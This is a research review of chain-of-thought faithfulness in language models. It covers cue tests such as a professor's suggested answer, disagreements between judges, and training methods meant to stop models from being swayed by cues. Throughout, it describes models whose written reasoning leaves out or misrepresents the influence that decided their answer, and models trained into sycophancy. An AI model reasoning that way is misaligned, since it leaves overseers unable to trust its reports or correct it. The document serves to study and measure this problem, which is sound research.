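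These results are dated, since the largest model tested was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the difficulty remains. A model that can answer an easy question unaided will give the same answer with or without its reasoning, whether or not that reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

A 2026 study found a related problem by comparing faithfulness tests with human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench*. To produce the labels, two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and selective explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here, because readers cannot see the model's actual process and can only label what looks unfaithful to them.

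*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) measured how well various signals predict these labels, using AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random unfaithful chain of thought above a random faithful one (0.5 is chance). Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.70. No purpose-built metric beat that, but a language model that read and judged the reasoning reached 0.78. In the version of the data the paper used, 69% of the unfaithful chains of thought led to wrong answers, compared with 52% in an earlier version, so the exact share is uncertain.

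They then looked at right and wrong answers separately. Among right answers, three metrics did somewhat better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, but two of them did so only when their scores were read in reverse. Among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, though the confidence intervals don't rule out small effects. The judge's AUROC fell from 0.83 on right answers to 0.68 on wrong ones.

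One of the reversed metrics deletes the steps one at a time and averages how much the answer's probability changes. A larger change is meant to indicate faithfulness, but among right answers, the chains of thought that experts had labelled unfaithful tended to show larger changes than those labelled faithful (AUROC 0.33). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer again without a missing step more easily if it really solved the problem than if it wrote an argument for an answer it could not reach alone.

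Angdembay and colleagues also found the reversal in an experiment without human labels. They gave models a hint towards the right answer on problems the models had first got wrong, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-deletion metric tended to score this reasoning as more faithful than reasoning on problems the model had solved without a hint. But they acknowledge that the comparison is biased towards this result, because a model can easily solve the second group of problems again even when steps are missing.

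### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

Cue tests have a different weakness. They fail an answer if its reasoning omits the cue, but Zaman and Srivastava argue in their paper on the professor cue that this treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Written reasoning compresses a computation spread across a large network, so it must leave things out. They think reasoning that doesn't mention the professor may still reflect part of what produced the answer.

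The evidence for this comes from applying two other tests to answers that had failed the cue test. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% among the small models. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the eligible cases passed the unlearning test. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test.

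They also measured how much of the cue's effect passes through the reasoning. In the bottle example, let "old reasoning" be what the model wrote without the professor in the prompt and "new reasoning" what it wrote with him there. The two effects on the probability of A are:

direct effect = P(A | professor, old reasoning) − P(A | no professor, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(A | no professor, new reasoning) − P(A | no professor, old reasoning)

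The indirect effect of the professor cue was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. So the paragraph about shrinking ice would probably still push the model towards A if the tester removed the professor. This is good evidence that such reasoning can affect the answer. But a model would also show an indirect effect if it merely copied the conclusion of an argument it wrote to suit the professor.

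A third experiment measured how often a model acknowledges the cue at least once in several attempts. With the professor cue and 16 attempts, the rate was close to 90% for Gemma and below 50% for the two small Llama models. With two less obvious cues, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete, but the chance of at least one acknowledgement can only grow with more attempts. If each attempt has a 13% chance, 16 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one acknowledgement, yet a user who reads only one attempt will usually see none.

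Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting the cue doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful, and the evidence supports this limited claim well. For oversight, though, leaving out the decisive influence can be as harmful as misreporting it. A reader of the bottle answer needs to know about the professor even if the paragraph about ice also contributed to the answer.

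### Who decides whether the model acknowledged the cue

Cue tests also depend on how accurately the judge detects acknowledgements of the cue. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own reading 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the answers contained an acknowledgement, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their analyses on answers that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

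*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three judges to the same 10,276 answers that 12 open models had changed to match a cue. The first judge, a list of 38 text patterns such as "the professor suggested", gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. The second used the same list, then passed anything it missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, and gave a rate of 69.7%.

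The gap was much larger for some cues. When the cue was somebody's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% according to the patterns and panel, and 53.9% according to Claude. The patterns and panel counted 883 answers as acknowledgements that Claude did not, and Claude counted two that they did not. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question and says that it "also" arrives at B. This mentions the professor but presents the answer as independent. Since the cue had changed the answer, Claude's stricter verdict fits the definition of acknowledgement used here.

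Claude was sometimes more lenient when cues were hidden in metadata, accepting a vague phrase such as "expected format" as a reference to the cue. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was most accurate overall. The choice of judge also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

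Results also depend on which text the judge reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young reports that keyword searches found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Judges can agree closely when the question is narrower. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), researchers changed the evidence in medical cases and measured how often neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. A word-matching rule gave 72.9% and a language model gave 74.3%. It is easier to judge whether a text reflects a change than whether it presents something as a reason.

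### What a training study has to rule out

When a model seems to acknowledge hints more often after training, the gain may come from how the judge scores its wording. A model could learn to begin with "The professor suggested A" and then argue for A as though it had reached the answer independently. A judge that matches text patterns would record a large gain, but one that checks whether the model gives the suggestion as a reason for its answer would not. Using the same judge before and after training doesn't solve this, because training changes the wording that affects the judge's score. It helps to score both versions of the model with a lenient judge and a strict one, and to have people label a sample of each version's responses.

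Changes in accuracy can also change a faithfulness score. If training makes a model worse at answering without its reasoning, more of its answers will change when a tester removes the reasoning, which raises the perturbation score. With human labels, better accuracy can look like better faithfulness. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues used, experts labelled 45% of the chains of thought behind wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those behind right answers. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80% without changing either rate, the overall share of unfaithful reasoning would fall from 26% to 20%. Reporting the two rates separately would show that neither had improved.

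In cue tests, training may also change how often the cue works. In the earlier example, the professor sways 40 answers out of 100 and the model acknowledges this in 10. Suppose the model then learns to resist him on 20 of the 30 questions where it used to follow him silently. He now sways 20 answers, and the model still acknowledges this in 10. The acknowledgement rate has doubled from 25% to 50%, and undetected influence has fallen from 30% to 10% of all answers. The fall in undetected influence is a real benefit, but both changes come entirely from the model resisting the cue more often.

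Comparisons between models have the same problem. In Young's data, cues swayed one model on 554 of 2,490 prompts and another on 1,308, so the two acknowledgement rates were measured on quite different sets of questions. A training study can report both the cue influence rate and the acknowledgement rate, and compare acknowledgements on the questions where the cue sways the model both before and after training.

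## Limited gains from prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and activation editing

Some researchers have used general-purpose methods to try to make reasoning more faithful. They changed the prompt, fine-tuned models on selected examples, or edited activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. Most of these attempts produced small gains or none, and in 2024 a group at Harvard concluded that faithful reasoning is inherently hard to elicit. The group's tables and later experiments support a narrower conclusion.

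### Breaking a question into subquestions

One early prompting method had the model split a question into easier ones. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of this method with ordinary chain of thought. In one version, the model sees the whole prompt and writes and answers the subquestions in a single response. In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call, without seeing the original prompt. In the bottle example, a subquestion might be whether water shrinks or expands when it freezes, and the model would answer it without seeing any mention of the professor. The model then rereads the original question with the subquestions and their answers, and picks an option.

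They tested an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four datasets.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one response | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Early answering score (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

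Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness measures and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. It was still 2 points more accurate than showing the model worked examples and having it answer without reasoning. But much of its resistance to the user's suggestion comes from hiding the suggestion while the model answers the subquestions. The method does not change the model, so there is no reason to expect the model's ordinary chain of thought to improve.

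The tests gave conflicting results when the model answered subquestions in a single response. Added mistakes changed three times as many answers as with an ordinary chain of thought, but the user's suggestion harmed the answers more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the scores and rated this version more faithful overall. It was worse as a guard against hidden influences, since the model never mentioned the suggestion in any of the reasoning they checked. The added-mistake result is also hard to interpret on two of the four datasets, where every question had only two options.

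### Showing a model examples of faithful reasoning

*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues at Harvard, 2024) tested whether models would imitate faithful reasoning if they saw enough examples of it. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all now outdated. The questions came from AQuA (algebra word problems), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

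Their only faithfulness measure was early answering, which cuts the reasoning off at different points and plots the probability the model gave its eventual answer at each cut. The score is the area above this curve. For example, if the probability is 40% with no reasoning, 60% with half of it and 100% with all of it, the curve's average height is 0.65 and the score is 0.35.

To build a pool of examples, they either generated one chain of thought per training question or sampled ten and kept the highest-scoring one. They then chose examples from the pool either at random or by highest score, with or without those that reached wrong answers, for a total of eight strategies. They put the chosen examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. When fine-tuning, they used the whole pool instead of a random selection. For comparison, they did the same with correct answers without reasoning.

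The table gives the faithfulness scores, with ranges covering the eight strategies. Most scores have a margin of error of 0.02 or 0.03. The group could not fine-tune GPT-4 because of technical problems.

| Model and dataset | Original model | Reasoning examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Fine-tuned on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AQuA | 0.49 | 0.48–0.52 | – | – |
| GPT-4, LogiQA | 0.21 | 0.21–0.28 | – | – |
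| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.04 | 0.04–0.11 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, AQuA | 0.64 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5, LogiQA | 0.40 | 0.40–0.47 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.30 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.29–0.36 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3, AQuA | 0.61 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3, LogiQA | 0.41 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 0.23 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.24–0.31 | 0.23 |

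Examples in the prompt raised the score significantly in 12 of 72 comparisons with the original model. Chance alone would produce about four significant differences, so the examples probably had a small effect. Half of the 12 came from GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where accuracy also fell from 90% to between 81% and 89%. This is the only clear case of the general trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy that Ley and colleagues describe. On LogiQA, one strategy raised both GPT-3.5's score, from 0.40 to 0.47, and its accuracy, from 47% to 54%. GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA may not reflect better reasoning. It scored almost zero at first because it knew most of the answers without reasoning, and anything that made it less sure of them would have raised the score.

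Fine-tuning on reasoning produced significant gains in 10 of 48 comparisons, six of them for GPT-3.5 on LogiQA. GPT-3.5's score there rose from 0.40 to as much as 0.51, while its accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the original 47%. The paper also reports that Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about 20 points, but this drop seems to be measured against the Llama fine-tuned on answers only, which reached 75%. Fine-tuning on reasoning changed accuracy by at most 6 points from the original model's 56%.

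Choosing faithful examples contributed little even to the LogiQA gain. Training GPT-3.5 on all of its single-sample reasoning gave a score of 0.49, and training on only the most faithful part gave 0.51. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, selecting examples this way added 0.01 on average. The average advantage was also 0.01 when the examples were in the prompt. The training signal was weak because a high early answering score often means only that the model couldn't answer the question without reasoning, and imitating reasoning about hard questions doesn't necessarily teach a model to depend on its reasoning. Sampling ten chains for the same question and keeping the best avoids this problem, but in fine-tuning it added only about 0.02 on average.

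The choice of examples also depends on the faithfulness metric used to rank them. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations with two such metrics and found that the rankings often led to different choices of examples for the prompt. They measured how the chosen examples affected accuracy, so their results don't show whether faithful examples lead to faithful output.

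The largest gain in the Harvard study raises doubts about early answering as a measure. Llama's score on LogiQA rose from 0.41 to 0.65 after training on answers alone, with no reasoning to imitate. This training may have made the model rely more on its reasoning or only made it more sensitive to missing text, and early answering cannot distinguish the two. GPT-3.5's score fell slightly after the same kind of training.

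### Newer prompting experiments

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, used GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They changed concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms, and measured how strongly each change affected the answer. Their score is the correlation between these effects and the importance the explanation gives to each concept, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

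No tested combination of instructions and number of worked examples was best for every model. On medical exam questions, asking for an explanation after the answer gave the small Llama its best score, 0.42, compared with 0.29 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The same instruction gave GPT-4.1-mini its worst score, 0.06, compared with 0.17. Hiding key concepts behind placeholders and having the model choose which ones to reveal before answering did not reliably help either.

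McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting strongly influences faithfulness, but their evidence is weak because they used only 20 test questions per dataset. The 90% confidence interval for the score of 0.42 runs from 0.12 to 0.70, and most of the other intervals are about as wide. There may well be real differences between prompts, but this experiment was too small to identify them. Hase and Potts found that their training method did better than prompting.

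### Fine-tuning for other purposes

Developers often fine-tune a model to improve it at a particular task, without trying to make its reasoning faithful. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) studied how this affects the model's reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on medical, common-sense or mathematical questions. The mathematical examples included worked solutions, and the others had only answers. They then ran early answering, filler-token and paraphrasing tests, altering the reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps.

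Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. The GPT-4 result is not very reassuring, because shortening the model's reasoning seldom changed its answers even before fine-tuning, so these tests left little room for a decline.

Llama became less faithful after training on the medical dataset MedQA or the common-sense dataset CosmosQA. Its answers stayed the same more often when the researchers cut its reasoning or replaced it with dots, but on average they changed more often when the reasoning was paraphrased. Together, these results are better evidence than any one of the tests, because a model that had only become less likely to change its answers would have done better on paraphrasing. Faithfulness also declined when the researchers trained more or fewer parameters.

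One response suggests what may have gone wrong. When asked to diagnose a patient with a painful eye, the fine-tuned Llama wrote at every step, in nearly the same words, that the symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention. Reasoning like this can't lead to a diagnosis, so the answer must come from something other than the written steps.

These results also conflict with those of Ley and colleagues. Both groups trained the same Llama model on answers without reasoning and measured early answering, but one saw large gains on two datasets and the other saw declines. The datasets, training details and exact scoring differed, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. McMillan and colleagues compared Llama models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The small model's score rose from 0.02 to 0.29, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. They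 point out that the untuned models gave rambling answers and were easily disrupted by small changes to the question, so the gain might partly reflect better instruction-following.

### Editing activations

Activation editing changes a model's internal state while it writes and leaves its weights alone. Ley and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Llama 3 has 1,024 of them at this size. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicted from the head's activations on a question whether the resulting reasoning would score above or below the median on early answering. They then took the two, four or eight heads with the best probes and shifted their output:

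edited output = original output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction that the probe associates with faithful reasoning, σ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength of the edit (0.25, 0.5 or 1). No setting significantly improved Llama's faithfulness on AQuA or TruthfulQA, and the edits tended to lower accuracy. The best heads and strengths also differed between datasets.

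The method has two likely weaknesses. Easy questions get low early answering scores, so a probe could do well just by recognizing them. In that case, shifting activations along the probe's direction would not change how the model reasons. A head can also carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *COMPASS* (2026) found several heads that encoded whether an attempt at a problem was right, but editing them changed the answer in only a few cases. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) varied the heads, their number and the direction of the edit, and found no dependable gain in correctness. One of its methods, applied to all 22 available heads, improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7. Neither experiment measured faithfulness, but both suggest that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which heads to edit.

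More recent work mostly uses steering vectors, which shift the network's main stream of activations. Cue tests provide a clear target for steering: reasoning that mentions the cue. Researchers can average the activations on such reasoning, subtract the average on reasoning that does not mention the cue, and add the difference at one layer as the model writes each new word. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead uses steering to study answers that models settle on before they reason.

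*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports that steering recovered up to 46% of unfaithful cases, with side effects below 5%. The recovery rate counts only reasoning that was initially unfaithful, and the paper separately reports the cases that got worse. The net improvement can be far smaller than the number of repaired cases. In one of the experiments described next, steering made 22% of responses start mentioning the cue and 16% stop, for a net gain of 6 percentage points.

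Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, testing three open models with four cues, including a Stanford professor's opinion and an unethical insider tip. Steering had almost no overall effect on the two smaller models, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the share of responses that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but by only 10 and 6 points on two harder sets of questions.

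Where steering worked, a vector built from one cue was about as effective on another cue as a vector built for that cue, and the same was true across datasets. A transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the new setting's own vector (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with its effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Shared test questions inflate the higher correlations, but the pattern remained when the researchers used separate halves of the questions.

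On MMLU, the professor's option was the final answer about as often as before, in 35% of responses compared with 32%. Among those responses, the share that failed to mention him fell from 31% to 5%. This looks like a large gain in faithfulness. But the published rates also allow a rough estimate for responses that chose some other option:

| Final answer | Mentions the professor, original model | Mentions the professor, steered model |
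|---|---|---|
| The professor's option | 69% | 95% |
| Another option | about 59% | about 86% |

Steering increased mentions by about the same amount whether or not the model gave the professor's answer. A reader who sees the professor's name in the steered model's reasoning therefore learns no more than before about whether he swayed the answer. This matches the policy of mentioning every cue. That policy would also explain why the vectors transferred so well, since all four cues are hints in the prompt. One effective vector came from optimizing the model to say it would consider the hints in the problem, without naming any of them.

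On a more favourable reading, some of the extra mentions may be accurate statements that the model considered the professor's view and rejected it, since the judge counted any mention of the cue. Telling these apart from false claims of influence would require a stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues caution that mentioning a cue does not establish faithfulness in the usual sense. Li and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between acknowledging a cue and an internal measure of its influence, but they had only 30 usable chains of thought, far too few to settle whether the two are related.

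*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) uses a different target for steering, the faithfulness of a model's explanation of its answer. It asks models questions that require an intermediate fact, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. An explanation counts as faithful if the person it names, here Ingmar Bergman, can also be decoded from the model's activations while it works on the question. The paper reports that steering raises this score, but the same score supplied the labels for finding the steering direction, and the explanations come after the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that steering would make a chain of thought more faithful on other tests.

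### No gain and no transfer are different failures

Ley and colleagues report that their improvements did not generalize across datasets. They mean that the same method worked on one dataset and not on another, since they drew the examples for each dataset from its own training questions. Most of their experiments showed no clear gain, even on new questions from the same dataset. The clearest gain was for GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, and they did not test whether it carried over to other datasets, such as algebra problems.

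Steering failed on most combinations of model and dataset, but vectors transferred easily to the settings where steering worked at all. Researchers who tried one vector on the smallest Gemma would have seen no effect and could have mistaken this for a failure to transfer.

The negative findings of 2024 on prompting and ordinary fine-tuning still hold in practice, because no recipe in these studies gave dependable gains across models and datasets. They are much weaker evidence that faithfulness is inherently hard to train. The fine-tuning examples barely favoured faithful reasoning, and the faithfulness measure rose most after training that contained no reasoning. The Harvard experiments also included no cues, so they could not have detected a model that became more open about what had influenced it. Training that directly rewards a model for resisting or acknowledging a cue gives it a much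 clearer target.

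## Training models to ignore cues

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt that contains a cue as it would without the cue. If it works, the professor's opinion no longer changes the answer to the bottle question, so there is no influence for the reasoning to leave out. Researchers have developed several versions since 2024. Some train the model to match the words of its response across the two prompts, others to match its internal activations, and others to match only how often it gives the answer the cue favours.

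### Learning from answers given without the cue

Chua and colleagues match the words of the response, in a method they call bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). For the bottle question, it would work like this:

1. The model answers the plain question. It reasons that water expands as it freezes and picks B.
2. The researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as the professor's view that the answer is A.
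3. They fine-tune the model to write the response from step 1 when it sees the prompt from step 2.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the model had picked D in step 1, the training would teach it to keep picking D. The cue favours a random option, so it is sometimes right. If every cue in training were wrong, the model could learn to avoid whichever option a cue names, and so would still be influenced by it.

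Chua and colleagues trained the outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo on a single kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer. They used 10,000 examples, half of them with reasoning, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. They used GPT-4 to write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varied where it appeared in the prompt.

Their measure is the biased reasoning rate, which uses only cues that favour a wrong option:

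biased reasoning rate = share of answers matching the cued option with the cue − share matching it without the cue

Before training, GPT-3.5 gave the suggested wrong answer on 35.5% of questions, compared with 12.5% when nobody suggested it. The difference, 23 percentage points, is the biased reasoning rate. After training, the model gave the suggested answer on 15.6% of questions, which lowered the biased reasoning rate to about 3 points. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is 0.14, so the training removed 86% of the effect.

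The rate is based only on the model's answers, not on its reasoning. Chua and colleagues treat it as a measure of unfaithfulness because the model hardly ever acknowledged a cue. They read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue and found acknowledgements for only two of the nine cues.

### Transfer to eight other cues

The test questions came from datasets not used in training. The control learned only from its own uncued answers.

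| Cue | Original model | Control | After BCT | Ratio, BCT to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 0.14 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Black square beside an option | 52% | 34% | 21% | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Misleading pattern in the outcomes of bets | 34% | 33% | 25% | 0.73 |
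| Wrong answer planted in an earlier turn | 33% | 32% | 25% | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% | 0.89 |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% | 0.63 |

On average, the rate for held-out cues fell by 16 percentage points, 11 more than in the control. The training therefore transferred, including to some cues that work quite differently from a user's opinion. Transfer to the black square was weaker than its ratio suggests, since more than half of that improvement also appeared in the control.

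Varying the wording of the suggestion during training mattered a great deal. When Chua and colleagues trained on one fixed wording, the average ratio for held-out cues was 0.80, not far below the control's 0.88. The amount of training mattered less, since 2,000 examples mixed into a much larger set of ordinary instructions still gave a ratio of 0.66.

The training did not make the model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each of 600 questions in ten ways and measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as in the control. The model had learned to discount added text that points to an answer, but it was still as sensitive to how the question was worded.

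### Matching activations, attention or answer rates

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried matching a model's internal activations on prompts with and without a cue. They first tested this without training. While the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 processed a prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

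Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), teaches the model to produce such activations by itself:

loss = average of ‖activation with the cue − original model's activation without the cue‖²

The average covers every layer, but only the text after the cue, where the two prompts are identical. Including other positions made training unstable.

ACT and BCT worked about equally well on four Gemma models. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, for example, avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Its rate rose from 86.0% to 86.7% with ACT and to 89.2% with BCT. The test questions came from a new dataset, but the cue was again a user's suggestion, so these figures don't measure transfer to other kinds of cue.

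Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match attention patterns, or how much weight the network gives each earlier word as it processes the next. On new questions, their attention consistency training (AttCT) cut the biased reasoning rate to an average of about 2% of its original value across five models.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), from Imran and colleagues, matches only how often the model gives the cued answer. It samples many responses to each version of a prompt and uses reinforcement learning with this reward for each response to the cued version:

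reward = −(rate with the cue − rate without it) × (T − rate with the cue)

Here T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model picks A in 40% of its responses when the professor favours A and in 5% when he is absent. A response that picks A then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the two rates converge, and it does not depend on the wording of the reasoning.

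All these methods use the model's own behaviour as the target, which is a problem if that behaviour is already bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT, on models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user was always right, until the models also confirmed wrong answers. Depending on the method, consistency training then reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, and it usually made it worse. A developer who trains a model to ignore cues therefore needs to check how it behaves without them.

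### Four methods on the same data

Each method came with its own models, data and tests, so the published results are hard to compare. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with all four methods. They used 1,213 questions and one cue, a suggested answer placed before the question. The models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning, so the study measures how much a cue influences the answer but cannot measure chain-of-thought faithfulness.

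Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running each experiment. Of the 27 outcomes they scored, 14 came out as predicted.

The next table shows harmful-cue following. Of the questions the model answers correctly without a cue, this is the share on which a cue for a wrong option makes it choose that option.

| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five held-out cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five held-out cues |
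|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method made the models follow the trained cue less, with a smaller effect on held-out cues. BCT left Llama's average unchanged because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The model followed a wrong answer planted in an earlier turn less often (58% of the time, down from 75%), but it followed an argument for a wrong option far more often (74%, up from 51%). BCT also made Gemma more susceptible to such arguments. Among cues that add text, Chua and colleagues had their weakest result on this same kind, and they suspected that the model copies flawed steps from the argument into its own reasoning. The models here answer with one letter and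 write no reasoning, so the cause must be something else.

RMCT transferred best, although on Gemma this was partly an artefact. The RMCT-trained Gemma model answered D on 54% of questions that contained no cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist any cue for another letter. Correcting for this bias nearly eliminated RMCT's advantage over BCT on held-out cues. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead.

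The control, fine-tuning on uncued answers, gave Gemma two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue but made Llama follow the cue more. Without this control, a study of Gemma would have greatly overestimated BCT's effect.

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero rates that Gautam and colleagues report for AttCT. Gupta and colleagues found the likely reason in the evaluation code, which tests new questions with the same cue wordings used in training. On that test, Llama's biased reasoning rate falls from 18.3% before training to 0.5% after AttCT with the original training data, but only to 6.2% with Gupta and colleagues' data, which lacks those exact wordings. Even rewording a suggestion can thus noticeably reduce the benefit, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

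#### Cues that are right

The earlier evaluations used only cues for wrong answers, so they could not show whether a trained model also ignores correct cues. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and gave it a cue for either the correct option or another wrong one. After BCT, the rate at which Gemma followed correct cues fell from 62% to 6%, and the rate for wrong cues fell from 57% to 5%. The other methods showed the same pattern on both models. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but they had predicted that every method would make correct cues less effective, and this held in every run.

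The training does little to teach a model to treat correct cues differently from wrong ones. About 80% of the cues in the training data favoured a wrong option. Even when a cue was right, the training target, which was the model's own answer without the cue, often disagreed with it. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT whose targets took the cue's correctness into account, but both mostly weakened the training.

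It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. The professor's line contains no evidence, and a model that cannot answer the question has little basis for telling a good tip from a bad one, especially if it answers in one letter. But users are often right, and a model that always discounts them will be less useful. The problem also occurs in larger models that reason before answering. Gupta and colleagues cite *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models became less willing to agree with a correct user after training with a target like BCT's. They also cite a more promising approach from *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Its models still performed well when the cue was right.

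#### Moving the cue

All the cues in the training data came before the question. The table shows how much of Llama's tendency to follow harmful cues each method removed when the same kind of cue appeared elsewhere in the prompt. A negative number means the model followed the cue more than before.

| | Before the question (trained) | Before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
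|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

For three of the four methods, moving the cue from before the answer options to after them removed nearly all the benefit. Cues near the end of a prompt tend to be stronger, but that doesn't explain the pattern. Among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect of those placed before the options and 17% of the effect of those placed after.

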